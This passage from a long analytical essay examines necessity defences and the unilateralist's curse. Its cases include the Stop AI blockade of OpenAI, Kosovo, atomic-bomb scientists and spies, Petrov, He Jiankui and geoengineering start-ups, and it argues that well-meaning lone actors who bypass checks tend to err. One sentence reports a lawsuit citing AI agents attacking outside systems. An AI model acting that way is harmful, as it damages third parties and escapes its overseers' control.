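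A company pleading necessity would also have to prove the danger. OpenAI's lawyers tried to keep Stuart Russell's testimony out of the Musk case, calling his views "speculative" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Yet in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Russell both signed a statement calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Lawyers often argue against things their clients have said, but a company that took both positions would be poorly placed to plead necessity later.

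### Protesters who pleaded necessity

Protesters have pleaded necessity more often than companies have, usually without success. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court heard the case of people who had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Arizona to protest against American policy in El Salvador. It ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, in which someone breaks a law other than the one they object to. The court reasoned that one such protest is unlikely to stop the harm and that people can always petition Congress.

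Climate protesters have had slightly more success with the necessity defence. In 2018 a Boston judge found thirteen people who had obstructed work on a gas pipeline not responsible by reason of necessity, but prosecutors had already reduced the charges to civil infractions. Ken Ward closed a valve on an oil pipeline in Washington State in 2016. The trial judge stopped him from arguing necessity and a jury convicted him of burglary, but an appeals court ruled in 2019 that he should have been allowed to put the defence to the jury. In 2020 a Swiss judge acquitted twelve activists who had played tennis in a bank branch to protest against the bank's fossil fuel investments. A higher court reversed the acquittals that year, and in 2021 the Federal Supreme Court largely upheld the convictions, finding no imminent danger of the kind the law required.

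Protesters in San Francisco have now made the plea in a case about AI. On 22 February 2025, some members of Stop AI, a small group that wants a permanent worldwide ban on AI development, chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could keep protesting on the pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

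Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher in her late sixties, was the first of them to stand trial in the city. Her lawyer planned to argue necessity and had subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a judge quashed the subpoena, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026). Russell testified for her. In 2026 the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts, though her lawyer said the judge then dismissed one, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. The judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she was due to serve seven (Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*). She surrendered in August 2026. NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail Tells OpenAI, Anthropic And Meta* quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher who supports her, as saying that the jury rejected her necessity defence.

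Juries do not give reasons, but the six elements suggest where her case was weak. She had not contributed to the danger, her padlock did little harm, and she stayed to answer for what she did. But even someone who accepted everything Russell said about AI could doubt that blocking one entrance for a morning would prevent any of the harm he described. Stronger evidence about the size of the danger would make the padlock look even less adequate as a way to avert it.

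It is harder to say whether Kaufmyn had a legal alternative. Protesting on the pavement was legal, but it would not have stopped OpenAI either. In November 2026 four campaign groups sought an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), citing incidents in which AI agents had attacked outside systems. Those incidents came after the blockade, so Kaufmyn could not have brought the same case in February 2025. Still, courts generally ask whether a lawful route was open, not whether it would have succeeded. Otherwise anyone who had lost a vote could say that voting was not an adequate alternative.

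### Kosovo and preventive force

The Commission's commentary excludes from Article 25 the use of force to rescue people abroad without the approval of the United Nations Security Council. NATO did this in 1999, when it bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Serbian forces from attacking Kosovo's Albanian majority. Russia and China would have vetoed a resolution allowing it.

The Independent International Commission on Kosovo concluded in 2000 that the bombing was "illegal but legitimate". It was illegal because the Security Council had not approved it. The commission called it legitimate because diplomacy had been exhausted and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from oppression.

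These reasons concern how badly the war was needed and how it turned out, so they support the claim that it was justified. They give less support to the claim that NATO had the right to decide, which is what legitimacy has meant here. NATO also could not have known the outcome when it began bombing. After the bombing started, Serbian forces drove out more than 800,000 people, and the commission accepted that NATO had failed to prevent this. The commission did not want "illegal but legitimate" to become a permanent category and proposed principles for bringing the law into line with such cases. Locke's warning about good princes applies here too, since Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo as a precedent when Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

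Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to design something better in *The Preventive Use of Force* (2004), a year after the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to remove weapons that turned out not to exist. Their two-stage scheme addresses the use of force against dangers that are not yet imminent, when mistakes are especially likely.

Under Buchanan and Keohane's proposal, a government must take its case to the Security Council before using force, show its evidence and agree to a later review. Afterwards, an impartial body goes to see what was there. If the danger was false or exaggerated, the governments that used force pay a penalty, for example by compensating the victims. If the danger was real, those that opposed action must share the costs. Buchanan and Keohane also considered letting a coalition of democracies authorise force if the Council was deadlocked, with the same review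 afterwards.

The scheme improves on Gross's model because the claimant has to commit to the review before anyone knows the result, and those who block action carelessly also face a penalty. A government could adapt it for the balloons. The founder would deposit a large sum and publish his forecasts for the monsoon, and independent scientists would compare them with the actual rainfall. But somebody has to be able to collect the penalty. No court could have made the United States pay damages for the Iraq war, and few firms could cover the losses from a failed monsoon.

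### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Some emergency claims concern technologies that nobody has invented yet. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery.

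His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade. The default condition has three features:

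- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes;
- the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems or to stop states from harming everyone;
- people's motives vary so widely that some of them would cause destruction even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom doubts that anyone could block every dangerous invention or make everyone's motives safe, so he looks mainly at very effective policing and stronger global governance. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software watches the recordings, and officers step in when someone starts to build a weapon. He thinks the possibility that the hypothesis is true gives some reason to develop the capacity for such powers, though he acknowledges that they could be abused. He does not claim that the hypothesis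 is true or recommend the tags.

Bryan Caplan had already described the main danger of the remedy in *The Totalitarian Threat*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which Bostrom co-edited. Past totalitarian states weakened partly because their rulers and citizens could see freer and richer countries elsewhere. A world government would have no such rivals, and better surveillance would make dissent harder, so a tyranny might never end. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed an alternative in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines, clean indoor air and secure software, so that a dangerous invention does less damage without anyone having to watch everybody. This would help against a pandemic, but probably not against a bomb made in a kitchen.

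The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with necessity, which is a plea to excuse a single act. It describes a permanent condition, in which the danger would last as long as people kept inventing things. Whoever took power to deal with it would have no obvious date for giving that power back. Under Article 25, a peril that someone merely fears as possible is not enough, and until somebody draws a black ball, its existence is only a possibility. Bostrom would answer that by then it may be too late. This is a good argument for preparing lawful institutions early, but a poor one for letting anybody act without them, because people who have time to prepare also have time to seek permission.

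### When the stakes are unlimited

When the claimed stakes are large enough, cost-benefit reasoning can favor bypassing a check even if the claim is unlikely to be true. Suppose the founder's unlicensed launch has a one in ten chance of disrupting the monsoon and killing a million people, an expected loss of 100,000 lives. Suppose there is also some small chance that only his launch will prevent a much larger disaster. If he simply compares expected lives saved with expected lives lost, the launch is worthwhile whenever that small chance, multiplied by the number of lives the larger disaster would take, is more than 100,000.

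| Lives at stake | Chance of success that would justify the launch |
| --- | --- |
| 10 million | More than 1 in 100 |
| 8 billion, roughly everyone alive | More than 1 in 80,000 |
| 10 million billion, including future people | More than 1 in 100 billion |

The bottom row uses Bostrom's cautious estimate, from *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), that 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future. Nobody can tell a chance of one in 100 billion from no chance at all, so the founder now needs hardly any evidence. Even with an expected death toll of a billion, he could justify the launch with a chance of one in 10 million.

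One reply is that the founder's opponents can make the same kind of calculation. The launch might also lead countries to blame each other for the weather and start a war that ends civilisation. If the chance of this is two in 100 billion, then by the same reasoning he should call off the launch. With numbers this small, nobody knows which chance is larger. In *Probing the Improbable* (2010), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that when a calculation produces a tiny probability, the chance that the calculation itself is wrong may be far greater.

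The founder also compares the launch with doing nothing, when he should compare it with waiting for the review. Suppose that the launch has a one in a thousand chance of saving 8 billion people, or 8 million expected lives. Suppose also that waiting two years lowers that chance by a hundredth, that the review would remove the danger to the monsoon, and that the regulator would then approve the launch. Waiting then loses 80,000 expected lives but saves 100,000 by removing the danger to the monsoon. Different numbers could favour launching now, but he would have to defend them and could not rely on the size of the catastrophe alone.

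Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that if the whole future is at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Enormous stakes therefore favour care over speed, unless the delay itself adds to the risk of extinction.

Some philosophers would change the calculation by ignoring extremely small chances or capping how much value can count. But Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that every theory must do one of three unpleasant things: sometimes risk everything for a tiny chance of a vast gain, refuse a minute extra risk however large the gain, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Hayden Wilkinson accepts the gamble in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) because he thinks the alternatives are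 worse.

A court can reject the founder's plea without solving that paradox. The International Court of Justice said in Hungary's case that a state must satisfy the conditions for necessity "cumulatively", so more than meeting one condition cannot make up for failing another. If the founder could have asked for a faster review and didn't, his plea fails whether he says he was saving a thousand people or 10 million billion.

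## How well do lone actors judge what is good for everyone?

The balloon founder's plea of necessity, like his other defences, depends on whether he is right that the particles would do more good than harm. He has studied the question for years and means well. But balloons are cheap, so other firms could launch them too. If ten firms could launch and nine decide against it, the tenth goes ahead because it has the most favourable view of the particles. Everyone, including the tenth firm, therefore has a reason to distrust that view.

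Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg describe the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It is the tendency of a harmful act to happen when each of several well-meaning actors can do it alone, even if none of them is reckless. In one of their historical examples, Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859, hoping for "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but their restraint didn't protect Australian farmland once Austin released his.

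### The arithmetic

Suppose several actors are each deciding whether to launch. The launch has a true value, which is positive if it would do more good than harm. Nobody knows this value, but each actor estimates it with some random error and launches if the estimate is positive. The errors are independent, and each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

Now let the true value be −1, so that launching is a mistake, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (about two thirds of them fall between −1 and +1). An actor wrongly launches only if his error is greater than +1, which has a probability of about 16 percent. He holds back with a probability of 84 percent. The chance that five actors all hold back is 0.84 multiplied by itself five times, or about 42 percent, so the chance that at least one of them launches is about 58 percent. With ten actors it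 is about 82 percent. If *p* is the chance that one actor launches and *N* is the number of actors, then:

P(at least one launches) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With twenty actors, the chance reaches 97 percent. Bostrom and his co-authors imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet with sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth goes ahead and the planet cools.

The most optimistic actor's estimate determines whether this harmful launch goes ahead. In a larger group, that estimate is likely to be further from the truth, even though each actor's judgment is no worse. On average, the most optimistic of five actors will put the launch's value at about +0.2, and the most optimistic of ten at about +0.5.

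Five actors can bring their joint risk back down to 16 percent if each demands more than a barely positive estimate. Each would have to hold back 96.6 percent of the time, because 0.966 to the fifth power is 0.84. To do that, each would launch only if its estimate were above about +0.8, which would take an error above about +1.8. Even with this extra caution, if the launch were a good one, with a true value of +1, at least one of the five would still go ahead about 99 percent of the time.

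The same assumptions allow a comparison with other ways for five actors to decide.

| Rule | Harmful launch (−1) goes ahead | Good launch (+1) goes ahead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One actor, picked in advance, decides | 16% | 84% |
| Anyone may launch on a positive estimate | 58% | Over 99.9% |
| Anyone may launch on an estimate above about +0.8 | 16% | 99% |
| A majority must favour the launch | 3% | 97% |
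| All five must favour it | 0.01% | 42% |

People don't seem to make this correction by instinct. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 participants, including elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers and judges. Baldava, who built a computer replication of one of the games, *Unilateralist*, explains that a group opens box A unless at least one member insists on box B. Each member has a private hint, of known reliability, about which box holds the money. Across the eight experiments, people often acted when their own information made acting look only slightly better than not acting, even though others might have known more. They also disliked being solely responsible for a bad result, which reduced the problem when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This is somewhat reassuring about the balloon firm,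 but no participant was making a decision about a real monsoon.

Expertise may not do much to improve a lone actor's judgement. The highest bidder in an auction has often overestimated what the item is worth, which economists call the winner's curse. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) reports that managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts at work, made this mistake in the laboratory as often as students did. Bidders usually improve with practice at the same game, but a lone actor who intervenes in the stratosphere can't practise first.

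### Ways to lift the curse

The simplest remedy is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. The founder could show his monsoon forecasts to the other nine firms and ask why they held back. This fails when the actors can't identify each other, or when the information is dangerous to share, as with a recipe for a pathogen. People also keep disagreeing after hearing the same facts.

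An actor who cannot talk to the others can still discount his own estimate by asking what he would believe about the launch if he learned that he was the most optimistic of everyone able to make it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the minimum estimate each actor should require before acting to get the best results on average, assuming that good and bad projects are equally common. The threshold is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four.

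Their earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), suggests an odder method in a footnote. Suppose five actors each see a light, green for a good project and red for a bad one, that is right 75 percent of the time. If everyone who sees green acts, a bad project goes ahead 76 percent of the time. If they each toss a coin first and act only on heads, that falls to 49 percent, while a good project still goes ahead 90 percent of the time. Few founders would agree to this, but the example shows that an actor can be right to hold back on evidence that would justify acting if he were alone.

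The third remedy, summarized as "comply in action, defy in thought", changes how people act on their beliefs but not the beliefs themselves. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would lift the curse, because height is unrelated to optimism. More sensibly, actors could defer to existing laws, hold a majority vote, or follow the result they would expect from such a vote. American microbiologists devised their own procedure in 1974, when they paused certain recombinant DNA experiments until they could discuss the risks together. The pause lasted until February 1975, when participants at a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

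These remedies follow what the paper calls the principle of conformity, under which each actor should become less likely to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often. The founder would most naturally follow it by waiting for the permit. The permit rule puts one body in charge of all the firms in the country, but it can't remove the curse between countries, because a firm can move to the country whose government is most optimistic about the particles.

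A vote raises the boundary problem again. If only the firms able to launch can vote, the monsoon farmers are excluded. So are companies that never bought balloons because they thought the idea was bad, which biases the vote towards launching. Bostrom and his co-authors raise both worries but don't resolve them.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The arithmetic assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If all ten firms rely on the same climate model and it is wrong, they will be wrong together, and the same might happen with many copies of one AI model. In the extreme case, where every actor has the same error, a harmful launch is no more likely with five actors than with one, so the chance is 16 percent rather than 58.

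Shared errors can reduce the risk from people who can act alone, but they also weaken safeguards that require agreement. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), which is about teams of AI agents, gives a calculation for two beliefs that are each wrong 20 percent of the time. If one wrong belief is enough to cause a loss, the loss happens 36 percent of the time when the errors are independent and 20 percent when they are fully shared. If both beliefs must be wrong to cause a loss, sharing the errors raises the rate from 4 percent to 20 percent. A launch that either of two people can order is like the first case, and a launch that needs both signatures is like the second. When both signatories learned everything they know from the same model, the second signature adds no protection. The majority vote in the table loses its advantage for the same reason.

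The first person to act may deserve extra suspicion. *Correlated Information Reduces Accuracy of Pioneering Decision-Makers* (2023) models agents who gather evidence, some shared and some private, until each has enough to decide. If the first of two agents decides wrongly, the shared evidence was probably misleading. The other agent's private evidence is likely to conflict with it, so that agent takes longer to decide. An agent is therefore more likely to be the first to decide when it is wrong. A founder who reaches his conclusion two years before the regulator may have done so because his private evidence happened to agree with misleading shared evidence, even if he thinks he is just quicker.

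Opinions that come from a single source can also help the lone actor's case. A commenter on the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* imagines a population in which 90 percent of people take their view from the same guru. Their agreement then amounts to one opinion, so a dissenter who has looked into the matter shouldn't count it as millions.

### Captured regulators and mavericks

The principle of conformity can recommend deferring to people who don't deserve it. If the permit office had hired half its staff from oil companies that want climate change ignored, its refusal would give the founder very little evidence about the monsoon. The 2013 paper also raises the concern that conformity could strengthen groups that are already powerful, and gives the example of a cartel of mafia bosses, whom the rest of society would rather see fall out with each other.

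Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, thinks that working institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on for further testing, because the later stages exist to catch the dangers. In his view, the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated fields and new technologies. Where corruption or regulatory capture has weakened the rules, he says, companies need to take on the responsibility themselves, by which he means being more careful. A corrupt permit office does not make the founder's own estimate more accurate, so it does not leave him free to trust that estimate, as he would like to conclude. He could turn to less compromised judges, such as a court, a scientific academy or the agencies of other countries.

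Daniel Ellsberg is a harder case. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, to the press in 1971. He would presumably have lost a hypothetical vote among everyone with the clearance to leak them, and Bostrom and his co-authors accept that this might seem an undesirable outcome. But many of those voters had helped to run the war that the documents discredited, so they weren't the neutral judges that the model assumes. The leak also gave the public and Congress information and left them to decide what to do about the war, whereas the founder's launch would leave them nothing to decide.

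The essay praising lone action lists others who did good by defying the people around them, among them Harriet Tubman, who led enslaved people to freedom, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who told doctors to wash their hands. Bostrom and his co-authors concede that it isn't clear their principle would have helped if they "backtest" it on history. They suggest that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that past societies may have been so hostile to dissent that the curse pushed them in a useful direction.

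The people on the list also have little in common with the founder. Semmelweis's colleagues could ignore him, and many did. The people Tubman led north wanted to go, and the slaveholders who objected were defending their own interests. Her case is a good argument for breaking an unjust law, but it doesn't involve well-meaning people disagreeing about what is good for everyone.

### When one actor can say no

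The curse also works in reverse when a good project needs everyone's agreement, because the most pessimistic actor then decides. With a true value of +1 and the same errors as before, five actors will all approve the project only 42 percent of the time, and ten only 18 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an explainer on an effective altruism forum, gives the example of a fund where one manager can block a grant that the other nine support. Each of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council has a similar power, which is why NATO did not expect the Council's approval over Kosovo.

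The founder can fairly use this argument. If his launch needed permits from ten separate agencies, any of which could refuse, the country would turn down many good projects. But the argument supports a different rule for deciding. A majority of five does nearly as well as the lone launchers on good projects, and far better on bad ones. In *Get Rid of Unanimity*, Bouton, Llorente-Saguer and Malherbe (2014) find that majority rule with a veto for members who need protection combines the advantages of majority rule and unanimity. A member who merely doubts a reform can vote against it without blocking it, and saves the veto for a reform that would harm her.

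Wrongly refusing a launch is also easier to correct than wrongly making one. After a refusal, the firm can apply again next year with better data, and only a year of cooling is lost. If a launch makes the monsoon fail, farmers cannot recover that season's rain.

### The atomic scientists

By June 1945 the American atomic bomb was nearly ready. Seven scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote to the government about what to do with it. In *The Franck Report* (1945) they said that they "do not presume to speak authoritatively" on national policy, but felt a duty to warn of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware". They argued that secrecy would protect the United States for a few years at most, and that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for an international agreement. They proposed demonstrating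 the bomb to representatives of all the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island.

Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that Secretary of War Henry Stimson was away, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, attached a note complaining that the report left out the lives the bomb would probably save. A military censor later inked out part of the report. The museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw it.

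Five days after the report, a panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi gave the opposite advice. They wrote in their *Science Panel's Report to the Interim Committee* (1945) that they could see "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems the bomb raised. Two groups of conscientious people who knew more about the bomb than almost anyone alive had looked at much the same facts and disagreed. If each scientist had been free to act on his own judgment, the outcome for everyone would have been whatever the most confident of them preferred.

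Leo Szilard, who had served on Franck's committee, tried again with *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), which he and 69 colleagues signed on 17 July. In an earlier letter asking colleagues to sign, he made a representative claim, arguing that the scientists were a sample of the population and, because the public did not know about the bomb, the only people who could form an opinion. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held on to the petition until August, and Stimson's assistant then filed it as secret, according to the Nuclear Museum. It never reached President Truman.

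These scientists had used the channels open to them without success. One of them, Eugene Rabinowitch, remembered feeling that they were "surrounded by a kind of soundproof wall". After Hiroshima they could speak publicly. They founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, and scientists' lobbying helped put American atomic energy under civilian control in 1946.

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, two physicists at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German communist who had fled the Nazis and joined the British team, had been passing on secrets since 1941. When he confessed in 1950, he said he had had complete confidence in Soviet policy, which is a claim about a cause more than about humanity. Hall's claim is closer to the founder's. He was 19 when he approached a Soviet agent in 1944, and he later said, according to the Los Angeles Times (1999),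 that he had worried about an American monopoly on atomic weapons. He gave this account half a century after the events, and The Independent's *Obituary* warns readers to treat it with caution.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. According to the Congressional Record (1997), Hall supplied crucial details of the design. Historians often estimate that spying saved Soviet scientists a year or two, but Franck's committee had expected other countries to catch up within a few years anyway. ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024) reports that the journalist David Lindorff argues the two spies made the world safer by ending the American monopoly. He may be right, but Stalin also approved the invasion of South Korea within months of his first test, and some historians think the bomb made him bolder. Hall could not have known which effect would be larger, and he had no way to take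 the design back if Stalin misused it.

At Los Alamos, too, many people could act alone. Suppose a hundred scientists there knew enough to be useful to a foreign power, and passing on the secrets had a true value of −2, twice as bad as the harmful launch. Each would have had only about a 2 percent chance of wrongly judging it a good idea, but the chance that at least one made that mistake would have been about 90 percent.

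A British court sentenced Fuchs to 14 years in prison, of which he served nine. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951 but never charged him. American codebreakers had read Soviet cables about the spies, but prosecutors could not use the cables in court, as the Washington Examiner's *Outed from the Cold* explains. Hall, by then a retired scientist living in England, said in 1997 he had been "immature, inexperienced and far too sure of myself". He added that he was not ashamed of the young man he had been.

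Joseph Rotblat took a third option, which was to resign. He was a Polish physicist who had joined the British bomb project because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first, and he left Los Alamos in late 1944, when it had become clear that Germany would not. His departure did not stop the project, but he needed nobody's permission to go, and if his judgement was wrong, the only harm was that the project lost one physicist.

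### Stanislav Petrov

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass such warnings to his superiors, but he told them it was a false alarm, although he could not yet be sure. He thought a real attack was unlikely to begin with only five missiles, and the ground radars showed nothing. A later investigation found that the satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flare of missiles.

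Petrov had no missiles to launch, though people sometimes describe him as the man who refused to start a nuclear war. He disregarded the computer's warning, although his instructions seemed to require otherwise, and gave his superiors his honest opinion, which they could have overruled. He made no claim to act for humanity and later said he had only been doing his job. The army reprimanded him for failing to keep his log properly. Experts still argue about how close the world came to war, since Soviet leaders would probably have wanted confirmation from radar before firing.

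Petrov mostly refused to raise an alarm, though other people depended on his judgment. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm could have deprived the Soviet leadership of several minutes' warning, but radar would soon have revealed the mistake. If he had reported an attack and his superiors had believed him, nobody could have corrected the mistake once they had launched their own missiles. Given his uncertainty, he risked the error that others had a better chance of correcting.

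### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to enter cells, because their father carried the virus. In a video he said, "I believe families need this technology," and added that he was willing to take the criticism on their behalf.

Many laboratories had the tools to do this. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had called it irresponsible to use edited embryos to start a pregnancy until the safety problems had been solved and society broadly agreed. Other scientists held back, but he went ahead. Several foreign researchers knew of his plans, and some say they tried to dissuade him. People able to judge the experiment had told him they were against it, so he did not have to imagine how a vote would go.

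His case also shows that evading review can harm a person's judgement. Chinese investigators and the court found that he had forged an ethics approval. A real ethics committee would have asked why the girls needed editing, since clinics could already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. It might also have noticed that his method could not reliably copy the natural mutation that protects some people from HIV. The edits differed from that mutation, and in one girl they disabled only one of the two copies of the gene. A third edited child was born in 2019. He has said that the children are healthy, but outside scientists have been unable to examine them.

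In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. China has since made it a specific crime to implant edited embryos. The girls will still live with the edits and may pass them on to their children.

### Iron and sulphur

In July 2012 a company from Haida Gwaii, an archipelago off western Canada, spread roughly 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific. It intended the iron to feed plankton, which would feed salmon and absorb carbon dioxide. The American businessman Russ George led the project, and the village of Old Massett had voted to lend it about 2.5 million Canadian dollars. The company hoped to repay the loan by selling carbon credits.

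Unlike the balloon founder, George had the support of a vote, but only one village took part. The Council of the Haida Nation, which represents the wider Haida people, distanced itself from the project, and many other people use the Pacific. The company had no permit from Canada's environment department, and members of the main treaty on dumping at sea had agreed in 2008 that such projects should go ahead only as legitimate research. Satellites recorded a large bloom of plankton. Fishermen caught many pink salmon the following year, which supporters credited to the iron, but salmon numbers vary widely and nobody had left a similar stretch of ocean untreated for comparison. Officials searched the company's offices in 2013, and the company removed George. No prosecution appears to have followed.

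The balloon firm closely resembles a real company, Make Sunsets. In April 2022 Luke Iseman, an American entrepreneur, launched two balloons in Mexico, each carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide. He had asked nobody, and the balloons carried no instruments to measure the effects. He then co-founded Make Sunsets, which sells "cooling credits" on the claim that one gram of sulphur dioxide offsets the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide for a year. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, citing the lack of notice and consent. The company moved its launches to the United States, where in April 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency demanded to know what it was releasing and on whose authority. Florida made such releases a crime the same year.

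Make Sunsets fits Armstrong's argument fairly well. He thought it unlikely that a single city would start a project of global consequence over the rest of the world's objections, and a few grams of sulphur dioxide have no measurable effect on the climate. Mount Pinatubo, which cooled the planet by about half a degree after it erupted in 1991, released some 15 million tonnes. Governments noticed and reacted while the stakes were still tiny. They acted separately, though, and the company moved from Mexico to Nevada, which is a small example of the unilateralist's curse between countries.

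Stardust Solutions, a better-funded company founded by former Israeli government scientists, has so far been more patient. It raised 60 million dollars in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle, and planned to begin tests on an aircraft as early as April 2026. It says it would deploy the particles only at the request of governments. The company is trying to persuade governments rather than bypass them, but its investors profit if governments say yes, so it has a stake in the advice it gives, much as ENOUGH did when it helped Congress with Section 1502.

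### The cases side by side

| Case | Claim | Check bypassed | Refusal or imposition | Result | Who answered for it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Franck and Szilard, 1945 | Mankind is unaware of the danger | None | Neither: they tried to persuade | Ignored before Hiroshima, influential later | Nobody, as they had bypassed nothing |
| Rotblat, 1944 | The reason for the bomb had gone | None | Refusal | The project went on without him | Himself, through his own career |
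| Fuchs, 1941–49 | Confidence in Soviet policy | Secrecy laws | Imposition | An earlier Soviet bomb | Fuchs, with nine years in prison |
| Hall, from 1944 | An American monopoly would be dangerous | Secrecy laws | Imposition | The same | Nobody |
| Petrov, 1983 | None at the time | Warning procedure, in part | Mostly refusal | A false alarm went no further | Petrov, with a reprimand |
| He, 2018 | Families need this technology | Ethics review and medical law | Imposition | Three children with untested edits | He and two colleagues |
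| Haida Gwaii, 2012 | More salmon, less carbon | Permit and treaty rules | Imposition | A plankton bloom, with disputed effects on salmon | George lost his post |
| Make Sunsets, from 2022 | Cooling the planet | Acted before any rule was ready | Imposition, on a tiny scale | No measurable cooling, and new bans | Nobody so far |

Refusals had better results than impositions in this table, but partly because a mistaken person can do less damage by refusing. Petrov and Rotblat may have been no wiser than Hall. The punishments also had little to do with the harm. Hall and Fuchs did much the same thing, but only Fuchs went to prison. The people who would have had to live with a Soviet attack or a depleted ocean had no part in judging anyone.

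Eight cases cannot show how often lone actors are right. These cases are included because people remember them, and people tend to remember catastrophes, narrow escapes and trials. The public learned about Petrov only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, and about Hall only when the American government declassified the cables. Nobody knows how many officers have quietly overruled a faulty warning system, or how many have wrongly dismissed a working one in an exercise. For every scientist like He Jiankui, there may have been fifty who considered the same experiment and decided against it, but no table lists them.

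A good result doesn't prove good judgement either. If a thousand people take a bet with a one in ten chance of success, about a hundred will win, and some of the winners will publish accounts of their success. To find out whether lone actors judge well, a researcher would need to list every occasion when somebody could have acted alone, including those when nobody did, and work out what would have happened otherwise. Biologists knew exactly how much iron went into the Pacific, but they still could not work out what would have happened to the salmon of 2013 without it.

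## Who holds an AI company to its promise to benefit humanity?

Most of the people who acted alone in these cases had no colleague with the power to stop them. Two leading AI companies have tried to appoint people with that power, giving a few directors or trustees the job of putting humanity ahead of investors. OpenAI made the larger promise in the Charter it has published since 2018, which states, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity."

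OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity, so an attorney general could hold it to its charitable purpose, but the Charter gives nobody else a right to complain. Its most unusual pledge concerns rivals that share OpenAI's values and care about safety. If one of them comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and suggests that a better-than-even chance of success within two years might be close enough. But OpenAI judges which rivals share its values, how close they are and how it will help them, so a rival that thought it qualified could do little more than ask OpenAI to keep the pledge.

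### Four days in November 2023

In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's for-profit business, and investors could not vote its members out. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Stokel-Walker (*As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he returned four days after his dismissal. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

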